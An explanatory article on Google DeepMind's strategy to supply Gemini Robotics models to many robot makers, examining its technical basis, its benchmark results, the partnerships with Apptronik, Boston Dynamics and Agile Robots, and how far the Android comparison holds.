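# Google DeepMind's plan to make Gemini the common AI model for many makers' robots

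## What Google DeepMind proposes, and why

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, wants robot makers to run their robots on Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and much of its search engine. Demis Hassabis, who led the division at the time, described the plan to WIRED in November 2025 as "a bit like an Android play". In the same interview, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind taps Boston Dynamics' former CTO*, he said he wanted "a Gemini base" that would work "almost out-of-the-box across any body configuration", humanoid or not.

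Google develops the Android operating system, which Samsung, Xiaomi and many other companies install on smartphones they design themselves. These companies compete on hardware, and the same app runs on nearly all of their phones.

A robot maker that joined such an arrangement would still design and build the machine, including its frame, motors, joints, cameras, hands or grippers, and battery, and usually the fast low-level software that holds each joint in position. The AI model would do what engineers have mostly had to program by hand for each task: identify the objects in the camera image, connect them with an instruction such as "pack the lunchbox", work out the order of the steps and output the movements. Roboticists call a particular robot body, with its own shape, joints and sensors, an embodiment. Hassabis's plan depends on a cross-embodiment model, which can control several different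 robot bodies or carry skills from one to another.

Google DeepMind divides the work between two kinds of model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs motor commands. An embodied reasoning model (ER) is a Gemini model that watches the scene, plans the steps of a task, calls the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress. With the lunchbox, the ER model would plan to put the grapes in before closing the lid, and the VLA would move the arm and fingers. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025), an article on Google's own blog, describes an early ER model that could also work without the VLA. It located the objects in front of the robot, predicted the path and grip needed to move them, and could then write code to carry out the movement.

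The comparison with Android is loose. A phone's operating system leaves most decisions to the user and the apps, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) model determines how the robot's arm moves, so the company that supplies the model has a part in everything the robot does. A bad VLA update could make the robot drop a kettle, which is more dangerous than a phone freezing after a bad Android update.

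Hassabis had used the comparison before he spoke to WIRED, after an interviewer suggested it. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, the host, David Friedberg, asked whether Google could build an equivalent of Unix or Android for robots, a question he had already put to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis replied that this was "certainly one strategy we're pursuing", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He said Google DeepMind was also pursuing vertical integration, in which one company makes both the robot and the AI that controls it, and was interested in fitting its latest models to specific robot designs. The "Android play" was therefore only part of the company's strategy, even in the year when Hassabis made the phrase known.

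### The reasons

A belief that robots lack software more than hardware best explains the Android form of the plan. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in May 2025 that whenever Google had tried to make robots truly useful, "the software wasn't quite there" (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Sergey Brin’s Interview at All-In Live from Miami*, 2025). Hassabis said much the same that September. He told Friedberg that the algorithms needed more development and that the general-purpose models underneath them had to become more reliable and better at understanding their surroundings, which he expected within a couple of years. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, made a related case in an interview with The Humanoid Hub. RoboHorizon's *DeepMind's Vision* (2025), a second-hand account, contrasts her idea of one adaptable intelligence with the industry's habit of building a separate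 "brain" for each robot. If every maker has to solve the same software problem, a company that solves it could supply the solution to all of them.

Hassabis did not think the hardware was finished, though. In the same September conversation, he warned that a company that builds factories for tens of thousands of robots too early may find a better design overtaking it six months later. In a Bloomberg interview summarised by the website Stellar Moments, he listed robot hardware, "especially hands", as a bottleneck alongside the algorithms and the shortage of data. According to Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025), DeepMind's robotics chief said in 2021 that the field was ten years behind the rest of AI, partly because data from the real world or from simulation is hard to gather. That shortage may be a better argument for a common model than the state of the software, since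 a model that learns from many makers' robots can draw on more data than any one maker could collect, but only if the makers are willing to share what their robots record.

Google DeepMind makes its robotics models by training Gemini further on robot data, rather than building a model for robots alone. Gemini is multimodal, meaning it handles text, images, audio and video together, and Hassabis argued in September 2025 that it had therefore already learned a good deal about the physical world. He gave the example of a person telling a pair of robotic hands at a table to put the yellow object into the red bucket. He said a multimodal model can bring general knowledge to an instruction like that, and a purely robotic model can't.

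Parada also told Meares that, before the launch of the first Gemini Robotics models, her team put a toy basketball hoop in front of a two-armed research robot called ALOHA and asked for a "slam dunk". She said the robot had never seen anything to do with basketball, but it dunked the ball on its first try. This is weak evidence, because it is one success reported on a company blog with no count of the failures, but it is a useful illustration. Gemini's ordinary training material must contain plenty about basketball, so the words already had a meaning in the model before anyone connected it to an arm. Parada also credited training the models on a huge number of tasks at once, instead of following the usual practice of repeating a single task until the model had solved it.

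General knowledge from text and video helps a robot understand an instruction, but not necessarily carry it out. A robot can know what a slam dunk is and still fumble the ball. Parada herself said dexterity comes naturally to people but is difficult for robots. Robots have to learn it largely from robot data, which is scarce. The benefit of starting from Gemini therefore depends on how much of a given job is understanding and how much is dexterity.

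Robots also vary in shape. Hassabis said in September 2025 that five or ten years earlier he had expected robots to take whatever form suited a particular task. He still expected that in factories and laboratories, because a production line and a lab bench need quite different machines. For homes and other everyday places, he had come round to humanoids, because steps and doorways are built for the human body and it may be easier to fit the robot to the world than the reverse. Brin called himself "the one weirdo" who was not a big fan of humanoids, and doubted that a robot needs the same number of arms and legs as a person.

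The two men's disagreement doesn't harm the plan. Part of its attraction is that a company supplying only the model doesn't have to guess which body will win. Parada's team ran the first models on ALOHA and on Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. The case for the plan would weaken if the market settled on similar humanoids. A cross-embodiment model would then have less to offer, and a manufacturer that trained a model only for its own robot might do just as well.

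Hassabis's remaining reason is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people across the whole range of mental work. He told Friedberg that such a system must understand the physical world as well as "the abstract world of languages or mathematics", and that this understanding was probably what robotics still lacked. He put Google DeepMind's Genie models, which generate interactive scenes from a text description, in the same programme. Parada told Meares that robots will eventually be "just another surface on which we interact with AI", like phones or computers. These views explain why an AI laboratory would work on robots, but they have little bearing on whose robots they should be, since a company with the same views could just as sensibly build its own humanoid.

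### Google's earlier robots

Google has tried owning the hardware. In 2013 it bought several robot companies, including Boston Dynamics, known for its walking machines, and put them under Andy Rubin, the co-founder of Android. Rubin left the following year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to the Japanese group SoftBank in 2017, and the carmaker Hyundai later took control of it. Brin says Google bought and later sold "five or so" robotics companies, at least two of which made humanoids. Alphabet also built its own robots at a unit called Everyday Robots. These one-armed, wheeled machines wiped tables and sorted rubbish in Google's offices. Alphabet closed the unit in 2023 and moved part of the team into Google's research division.

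Brin blames the software for all of this, though Rubin's departure and Alphabet's cost-cutting in 2023 probably contributed too. Still, his account helps explain the present plan. Google spent ten years with robot bodies it could not make useful enough, and now believes that it has the missing software and that other companies can supply the bodies.

The idea of a common software layer for robots is older than Gemini Robotics. Intrinsic, a robotics software company that started inside Alphabet, now belongs to Google and works with Google DeepMind. PodRocket's *Google's Secret Robotics Play That Nobody's Talking About* also applies the phrase "Android of robotics" to Intrinsic's platform. Intrinsic's technology chief, Brian Gerkey, co-created the Robot Operating System, free software that more than a million developers have used. That system gives the parts of a robot a standard way to exchange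 data but leaves engineers to supply the skills, which Google DeepMind wants to make common too.

Given this history, it looks odd at first that Google DeepMind, which means to rely on other firms' hardware, hired Aaron Saunders in November 2025 to run its hardware engineering. The Decoder reports that Saunders led engineering teams at Boston Dynamics as a vice president from 2018, became its technology chief in 2021, and had a large part in developing the humanoid Atlas and the four-legged Spot.

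A plausible answer is that a model for many robots has to cope with hardware faults. Motors overheat, gears have play in them, and two hands of the same design don't grip quite alike. Engineers who have built such machines know which of these faults a model can learn to correct and which the manufacturer has to fix. Google DeepMind also needs its own robots for collecting data and testing models, and if hands are a bottleneck, as Hassabis believes, it has reason to work on hand design without waiting for partners. The hire would be equally useful for vertical integration. The Independent's *Google DeepMind eyes AI robots after hiring Boston Dynamics CTO* interpreted it that way, and said that Google wants to build robots that match or beat people at tasks. Hassabis had said two months earlier that both strategies were open, so the appointment doesn't show which one Saunders was hired for.

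### The plan after Hassabis

In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's technology chief, took over its daily management from Hassabis, who became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described a shift of power from London to California and two competing explanations for why Hassabis had stepped back. The robotics plan was so closely associated with him in public that it might well have ended when he did so.

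Kavukcuoglu kept it. He gave his first interview in the new role in September 2026, on stage in San Francisco, to Jessica Lessin, the founder of the technology publication The Information. The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* calls him Google's chief AI architect, while its follow-up article, *In Robotics, Google Goes Android to Tesla’s Apple*, calls him chief executive of Google DeepMind. The follow-up's headline compares Tesla, which is developing both a humanoid robot called Optimus and the AI that controls it, with Apple, which makes both the iPhone and its operating system.

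In NetEase's more detailed Chinese account of the interview, carried in Sina's *谷歌机器人战略* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said Google's core strength is its models, not the robot chassis. He said Google wants to work with other robot companies so that they use its system and intelligence reaches all robots safely. He presented Gemini Robotics as a natural extension of Gemini, with the model that already handles text, images and sound now handling physical control as well. Hassabis had made the same argument a year earlier.

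Kavukcuoglu cited Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, as proof that AI can work in the physical world at scale, and called it a very safe way to show this. Waymo is good evidence that Alphabet can run autonomous machines among the public. It is weaker evidence for the Android plan, because Waymo's cars are similar and all do one job, while the plan needs a single model that can control robots as different as a factory arm and another company's humanoid.

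He also did not entirely rule out a Google humanoid, but said the emphasis for now was on models and partners. According to the same account, Brin took a similar line in 2007 and 2008, when people asked whether Google would make its own phone. Google was then preparing Android devices with the phone maker HTC and the network operator T-Mobile. Years later it released its own phone, the Pixel, which competes with those of its Android partners.

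On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new vision-language-action (VLA) model that Google DeepMind calls its most capable, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. On its product page, *Gemini Robotics*, Google DeepMind now offers "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot", a bolder promise than the previous year's "almost out-of-the-box".

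## How one model controls different robot bodies

A model moves a robot by outputting numbers, and it needs more of them for a body with more degrees of freedom. These are the independent ways the body can move, usually one per joint. Two seven-joint arms, each with a simple gripper, need 16 numbers per command, 14 for the joint angles and two for the gripper openings. The SharpaWave hand, which Google DeepMind has used on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2, has 22 degrees of freedom, so a pair needs 44 numbers for the hands alone. *Physical AI* (2026) counts seven joints in each arm, six in each leg and three at the waist for one version of the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. That makes 29 without the hands, so a body with the same layout and two SharpaWave hands would need 73 numbers.

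A recorded skill is roughly a list of such commands, with the camera images that went with them. A robot with a different body can't simply replay it. Suppose an arm has two 30-centimetre segments, held in a straight line and raised 30 degrees above the horizontal. Its gripper is 52 centimetres out from the shoulder and 30 centimetres up. On an arm with 35-centimetre segments, the same angles put the gripper almost 9 centimetres further out and 5 centimetres higher, so it misses the mug. The commands can also differ in length because some arms have more joints than others. The arms of the research robot ALOHA have six joints each, while those made by the German company Franka have seven.

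Engineers can instead record the gripper's position in space and let software work out the joint angles for each arm. This corrects for the length of the arm but leaves other differences. The second robot's camera may have a different angle, and its elbow may hit a shelf that the first robot's elbow cleared. A pincer's grip on the rim of a mug is a poor guide for a five-fingered hand that could wrap around the mug. A humanoid also has to stay upright. *Physical AI* points out that it can reach farther by bending at the waist, but only into postures that its feet can support with the load in its hands.

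### From an instruction to a movement

Google DeepMind's two-model design spares the embodied reasoning (ER) model much of this difficulty. The company's documentation for the current ER model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as its only output, so the model never has to produce joint angles. The vision-language-action (VLA) model does that instead.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier generation of both models, gives the example of a person asking a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the ER model looks up the itinerary and a weather forecast, chooses suitable clothes and writes a plan. One line of the plan is "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The ER model sends that line to the VLA, which it calls like any other software tool. The VLA divides the line into steps that take a few seconds each, such as picking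 up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can also write out even smaller steps, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it outputs the movement.

Other software then has to make the motors carry out the movement. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on training Google DeepMind's on-device model for the G1, describes one way to divide the work. The on-device model is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, without a network connection. It receives images from two cameras in the G1's head, along with the robot's joint positions and posture. It outputs target angles for the arms and hands, a walking speed and a direction to face. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, converts these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The VLA outputs 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only when the robot has finished it. If the jacket slips early in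 that interval, more than a second passes before the VLA can respond.

Even with one model for every robot, someone has to build and test a controller for each design. On the G1, the controller handles much of what is specific to that robot's body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) doesn't explain how the VLA and the controllers divide the work on Apollo 2.

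While the robot moves, the ER model watches the video to judge whether the step is going well, when it has finished and whether to try again. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports two tests of this ability. In one, the model sorted video frames into five levels of progress, from just begun to nearly complete, and chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. In the other, it looked for the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and reached 91.3% accuracy with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size could easily overfill a cup, though it hardly matters when the robot is about to start another task.

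Retrying matters because small failure rates add up. A robot that gets each step right nine times out of ten would finish a nine-step job without a mistake only about 39% of the time. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* compared different planners on eight long tasks, including a nine-step one, putting blocks in a drawer. The VLA alone scored at most 44% for progress, while the ER model and VLA together often scored near 80%. Replacing the ER model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, while keeping the same VLA and robot bodies raised the total failure rate from 22% to 44.5%. Most of the increase came from bad plans, which accounted for 9 percentage points with the ER model and 25.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

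The ER model can also work without Google DeepMind's VLA. Hansen and Xu connected ER 2 to Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot through the robot's existing software commands for walking and moving its arm, and Spot fetched a snack on request. This is probably the easiest way to bring Gemini to an unfamiliar body, but the manufacturer must already have made the robot able to walk and grasp. A plan written as text can also cover different machines, and Google DeepMind has shown Apollo 2 and a two-armed Franka robot sharing a job.

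### Pooling data from many robots

Controlling the joints directly is harder, and the main approach has been to train one model on recordings from many bodies. In 2023 Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories pooled their recordings in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment. It held more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot attempting tasks. The researchers used part of it to train two models, RT-1-X and RT-2-X, together known as RT-X. To make the recordings compatible, they reduced most actions to seven numbers, for the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it was open. They didn't align the robots' cameras or coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could produce different movements on different machines.

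Pooling the data still helped several laboratories that had fairly little of their own. On their robots, RT-1-X had an average success rate about 50% higher than the methods those laboratories had developed, a relative gain equivalent to going from 40% to 60%. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than a model trained on that laboratory's robot alone. The researchers concluded that RT-1-X was too small to absorb so much variety, since the much larger RT-2-X did do better. In tests on a robot from Everyday Robots, RT-2-X was also about three times as successful as its predecessor, RT-2, at skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in those of the robot being tested.

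RT-X mostly covered single arms with grippers, which are much more alike than a tabletop robot and a humanoid. The first Gemini Robotics model, in March 2025, covered a wider range of bodies but relied more on separate versions. Google DeepMind trained it mainly on the two-armed ALOHA 2, then trained other versions for a pair of Franka arms and for Apollo. According to a footnote in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the Franka and Apollo versions could do little beyond variations of the tasks they were trained on. The first on-device model, released in June 2025, also needed a different set of weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, for each body. A robot maker that needs its own weights has something closer to a custom product than a common model.

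### Motion transfer

Gemini Robotics 1.5 used one set of weights to control ALOHA, the paired Franka arms and Apollo. Google DeepMind trained it with a method it calls motion transfer, which is meant to let skills learned on one robot body work on another. The training data combined recordings from the three robots, covering thousands of tasks, with text, images and video from the internet.

To measure how much motion transfer contributed, the team compared versions of the model trained on only one robot's recordings, versions given ordinary training on all three robots' recordings, and the full model, which learned from those same three sets with motion transfer. Recordings from other bodies generally improved performance in new surroundings and with new objects or instructions, and motion transfer improved it further. This comparison is fairer than the report's comparison with the older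 on-device models, which had less training data. The team also ran the competing models in turn on the same physical robot, so that a change in lighting or a worn joint would affect them all.

A harder test gave each robot tasks that only another robot had practised. ALOHA managed tasks from the Franka recordings, the Franka arms managed tasks from ALOHA's, and Apollo managed some of ALOHA's too. Models trained on one robot did poorly here. The benefit of motion transfer also depended on how much data a robot already had:

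- ALOHA had a large dataset, and simply adding other robots' recordings did less for it. Motion transfer made the additional recordings more useful.
- The Franka arms had a moderate amount, and gained both from the added recordings and from motion transfer.
- Apollo had little data and gained most from the other robots' recordings, but motion transfer added less.

The team suggested that a humanoid may differ too much from the other robots for the method to match up their movements well. This matters for the Android plan because a manufacturer's unusual new robot will probably be like Apollo, with few recordings and a body unlike the others. It would still benefit from pooled data, but perhaps not much from the method designed to make pooling work.

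The report's main text describes motion transfer as a new architecture and training recipe that align the different bodies and extract what their movements have in common, but it gives no equations and doesn't explain how the alignment happens. It also doesn't give the hours of recordings from each robot, so an outside researcher can't work out how much data would be needed from a fourth body. The report does state that the model was no more dexterous than the previous generation.

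### Whole bodies and fingers

Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, focused on these weaknesses. Earlier versions had controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. The new VLA could control Apollo 2's whole body. In Parada's example, the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it a few steps to some shelves and puts it in a green bin on the bottom shelf. She acknowledged that the robots still needed to move faster.

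A MarkTechPost article republished by the technology site gmagazine gives success rates for the same model weights on three hardware setups: Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands, Apollo 2 with simpler Inspire hands, and the two-armed Franka Duo with Robotiq grippers.

| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
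| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
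| Franka Duo, grippers | Assemble kits of tools or parts | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The 22-degree-of-freedom hands succeeded between 32% and 92% of the time, depending on the task. They unscrewed a light bulb successfully more than twice as often as they screwed one in, though both tasks use much the same twist of the fingers. Screwing in is probably harder because the bulb must first be lined up straight with the thread. The hands failed more often than they succeeded at sealing a ziplock bag, which Parada's announcement gives as an example of the model's dexterity.

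These figures are good evidence that one model can operate very different hands, but weaker evidence that skills learned with one pair transfer to another, because each arrangement had its own tasks. To show transfer, the team would have to teach the model the light-bulb task on one pair of hands and test it on the other.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026 and covers over 200 tasks. Parada's team says on the product page that the model can control "any type of robot", from tabletop machines to full humanoids, and that it adjusts a robot's balance as it steps, squats and bends. The team also says the model has "human-level dexterity", which Parada had described in July as something they were still working towards. The page gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much the new model has improved on the 32% success rate with a dustpan.

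Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's newest Gemini models, can build a simulated practice space for robots from a single camera view. More than 90% of the test runs during the development of Gemini Robotics 1.5 took place in a simulator, and the team had to match the simulated scenes carefully to real ones in both appearance and physics. Building a scene from one image could save much of that work, and would let a robot rehearse in a copy of a customer's room. But one image doesn't show what is behind a box, how heavy the box is or how easily it slides. A robot that practises with the wrong weight or friction may learn a grip that fails on the real object.

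### What "any robot" can mean

In its broadest sense, "any robot" means that the model can control a body without new data from it. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5, it said motions could transfer "without needing to specialize the model to each new embodiment". ALOHA, the Franka arms and Apollo did work this way, but the training data included recordings from all three, and only the task was new to the robot. The 2026 results for Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo also come from robots that Google DeepMind had available, and nothing in the July announcement suggests that those bodies were new to the VLA. Neither set of results is good evidence for a robot maker that the VLA will work on a machine missing from its training data.

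Parada makes a more modest claim, that On-Device 2 can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Her team demonstrated this on a Dexmate robot, arms from Trossen (which also makes ALOHA's arms), and the SO101, a cheap arm that hobbyists can 3D-print.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives results for two of these robots, neither of which the model had encountered before this additional training. On the SO101, the success rate rose from 6.7% with the least data to 53.3% with the most, while the previous on-device model reached only 6.7%. On the Dexmate robot, the new model's success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, and the old model's from 13.3% to 33.3%. This is the strongest evidence so far for the cross-embodiment idea, because the bodies were new and the improvement over the older model was large. But the SO101 still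 failed almost half the time, which is too often for most paid work.

Google DeepMind plots those success rates against the average hours of data per task. A manufacturer that wants its robot to do twenty jobs may therefore need far more than a few hours in total, unless training on the earlier jobs helps with the later ones. For comparison, Google DeepMind (2025) said the first on-device model could learn a new task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations.

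Parada's team also makes this narrower promise on the product page for the whole family of models, where it says the technology "can be adapted to any bi-arm robot in just a few hours". That covers many factory and laboratory machines, but not every type of robot.

Other results depend on specialised training for a particular body or set of tasks. The March 2025 versions for the Franka arms and Apollo relied on such training, as did some of the Gemini Robotics 1.5 results. For that model's long tasks, the team first trained it further for the Franka arms but used the common version unchanged on ALOHA. In the more recent *CLIFT*, repeated rounds of training turned the on-device model into a specialist for the G1.

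Humanoid makers that don't want to depend on a network connection may well need this kind of training. Google DeepMind lists robots with many degrees of freedom among On-Device 2's known limitations, and tested it mainly on stationary two-armed robots. The larger VLA has controlled Apollo 2 from its feet to its fingertips, but nobody has shown a new humanoid learning to do the same from 200 examples.

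## Partners, terms of access and the commercial case

Nobody has shown the full VLA controlling a humanoid that was not in its training data, so a humanoid maker that wants Gemini has to work closely with Google DeepMind. Three robot companies have announced such partnerships: Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. They were the three partners Parada thanked when she introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

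### The three partners

Apptronik, based in Austin, Texas, was the first partner to join, in December 2024. Demaitre (2024) wrote in *Apptronik partners with Google DeepMind to advance humanoid robots with AI* that Apptronik would provide the humanoid and Google DeepMind the AI.

Apptronik now supplies data as well. Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026) describes a building of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin where Apollo 2 robots practise customers' tasks, either on their own or under a person's remote control. The recordings help to train Gemini Robotics. Apptronik collects data the same way at Google DeepMind and at customers' sites, including those of Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO. Apollo 2 comes with legs or on wheels, and Apptronik designed the wheeled version to meet existing safety standards for mobile industrial robots, which makes it easier for factories to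 adopt. But Apollo 2 is mainly for gathering data. The commercial product is to be Apollo 3, which had not yet come out in June 2026.

Google also owns part of Apptronik. Apptronik's *Press Releases* list Google among the investors in a $350 million funding round in February 2025, which Mercedes-Benz joined the following month. A year later Apptronik (2026) announced another $520 million from investors including Google and Mercedes-Benz, taking the total above $935 million. Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026) lists Google among the new round's lead investors. Apptronik doesn't disclose how much Google invested, so the size of Google's stake isn't public.

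*Apptronik's Minimal Early Funding*, by the research firm Sacra, calls Apollo Google's "exclusive humanoid platform" for Gemini Robotics. That is no longer true, if it ever was, because Google DeepMind now works on Atlas too. In its own releases, Apptronik describes a strategic or research partnership and doesn't claim exclusivity. Apptronik has also kept other suppliers. It began working with the chip company Nvidia on robot learning in March 2024, and a year later, after signing with Google DeepMind, it was using Nvidia's simulation software for Mercedes-Benz.

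Boston Dynamics, which Google once owned, announced its partnership with Google DeepMind in January 2026 at CES, the technology fair in Las Vegas. Boston Dynamics (2026) said the two companies would research together at both their sites to put Gemini Robotics models on the new Atlas robot, starting with car making. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* adds that the research would use a new fleet of Atlas robots. Boston Dynamics' *Our robotic future* places Atlas's first industrial deployments at a new Hyundai car plant in Georgia.

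Boston Dynamics had already formed a partnership with the Robotics & AI Institute to train Atlas by reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through trial and error (Boston Dynamics, 2025), so not everything Atlas does can be credited to Gemini. The success rates that Google DeepMind released in July 2026 covered Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo, but not Atlas.

The German company Agile Robots followed in March 2026, with the deal that most resembles Android of the three. According to Particle's *Google DeepMind Partners With Agile Robots to Embed Gemini Robotics*, Agile's deployed robots are to run the models, and Google DeepMind will use data from their work in factories and warehouses for training. The first targets are electronics, cars, data centres and logistics. Agile claims more than 20,000 systems, far more than any humanoid maker could offer, but that figure covers its whole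 business and is not the number of robots running Gemini. Since 2023, Agile has also owned Franka, whose arms appear in many of Google DeepMind's tests.

In June 2025 Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* gave examples from four trusted testers, the old term for early-access partners: Agile Robots, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, and Enchanted Tools, a French maker of service robots. Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics later signed research partnerships. Testing a model commits a company to very little, so it doesn't show that Agility or Enchanted Tools plans to sell robots that run on Gemini. There is even less evidence of such plans for Dexmate, Trossen and the makers of the SO101, whose machines only appear in Google DeepMind's demonstrations.

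### Who can use which model

Companies outside this group can use the planner but not the models that move the robot. Google first opened an ER model to all developers in September 2025. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes it as the first Gemini Robotics model to become broadly available. Developers can use its successor, ER 2, through Google AI Studio, a website for building software on Gemini, and the Gemini API, which lets them call the model from their own programs. Google also offers ER 2 to businesses in a private preview on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

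Google DeepMind restricts the VLA and the on-device model to early-access partners. The newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is also open only to Google's robotics partners, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Anyone else can join a waitlist. Google DeepMind warns applicants in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that it hasn't tested the models on every make of robot.

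Parada's team lists no price on the product page, and no terms for manufacturers that want to sell robots containing the VLA. This is a practical obstacle for a company designing a humanoid, which can get quotes for motors and cameras but can't yet work out how much Gemini would add to the cost of each robot.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The best evidence that the partnerships could lead to paid work comes from tests at two Mercedes-Benz plants, at Sindelfingen in Germany and Kecskemét in Hungary. Google DeepMind announced the results in November 2026 together with Gemini Robotics 2.5. The job was kitting, which means collecting parts in the order the cars on the line will need them. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how Apollo 2 picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and put them in the right containers. An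 ER model kept track of the job while the VLA moved the arms and hands. The tests had a 96% success rate.

Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training (extra training on top of the general model) and lost little performance when it moved to the real production line. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported his comments in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The small loss is encouraging, because robots often do much worse outside the laboratory. But a few weeks of preparation for one job falls short of "out-of-the-box" use, and the 96% success rate is weak evidence of how the model would do at other jobs. In Google DeepMind's own tests, the same model scored 52% at brushing rubbish into a dustpan and 40% at folding trousers.

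凤凰网 points out that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the production line. The site describes the robot as working autonomously but doesn't report how many times a person stepped in. In other tests the new VLA worked 20% to 30% faster than the old one, but that doesn't show whether Apollo 2 can keep up with the line.

More attempts give a more precise estimate of a robot's success rate. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to roughly 95% to 97%.

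The meaning of the 96% figure also depends on what Google DeepMind counted as a success. If it applies to each pick and misses are independent, the robot would get ten picks in a row right only about 66% of the time. If a success means a whole container of ten brackets, each pick must have worked about 99.6% of the time, a much better result. A robot that succeeded on 96% of picks, noticed every miss and retried once with the same chance of success would complete all ten about 98% of the time, so the ER model's ability to spot failures may help Mercedes-Benz as much as better fingers would.

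For example, a robot that made one pick every 30 seconds would make 960 in an eight-hour shift and miss about 38 of them. Dropping a bracket back into the bin wastes only a few seconds, but putting the wrong one in a container could delay a car's assembly.

Ken Macken, who runs the robotics company Workr, told Assembly Magazine that manufacturers bring in robots for jobs that need "100% precision, every single time". He was arguing against relying on AI reasoning for tasks such as reading gauges. Most human workers could not meet that standard, but a carmaker that has to pay someone to watch for the remaining 4% may save little by using the robot.

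In July 2026, before Google DeepMind announced the trial, Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at the company, said that true dexterity was still a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Rao added that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently. If Rao is right, the last 4% could take much longer than the few weeks that Cardenas described.

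Mercedes-Benz's trial of Apptronik's Apollo robot is still a proof of concept. The carmaker signed a commercial agreement with Apptronik in March 2024, and a year later Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* (2025) reported that it was testing Apollo and Google DeepMind's software in Berlin. The result from working production lines came 32 months after the agreement. Mercedes-Benz and Google both own shares in Apptronik, so a verdict from a customer without a stake in the company would be stronger evidence.

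### How far the comparison with Android holds

Google publishes Android's core code, so any company can modify it and sell devices that run it. Amazon did this with its Fire tablets, which don't come with Google's app store. But Google keeps the weights of its robotics models closed, so if it dropped the VLA or changed it in a way a robot maker disliked, the maker would have no public version to continue developing.

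A larger difference is how Google would earn money. It can let phone makers have Android for little or nothing because it earns money from search advertising and commission on app store sales. A robot doing factory work wouldn't generate either kind of income. Google would probably have to charge for the model itself, by the robot or by the amount of data processed, or rely on its shares in companies like Apptronik rising in value. It hasn't announced which it will do.

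Even a modest fee for Gemini could add significantly to the cost of a robot. Sacra says Apptronik aimed to design its Apollo robot with parts costing less than $50,000 in total. At a hypothetical price of $500 a month, Gemini would cost $30,000 over five years, more than half that target. A factory might pay that for a robot that worked two shifts a day, but a family would be much harder to persuade.

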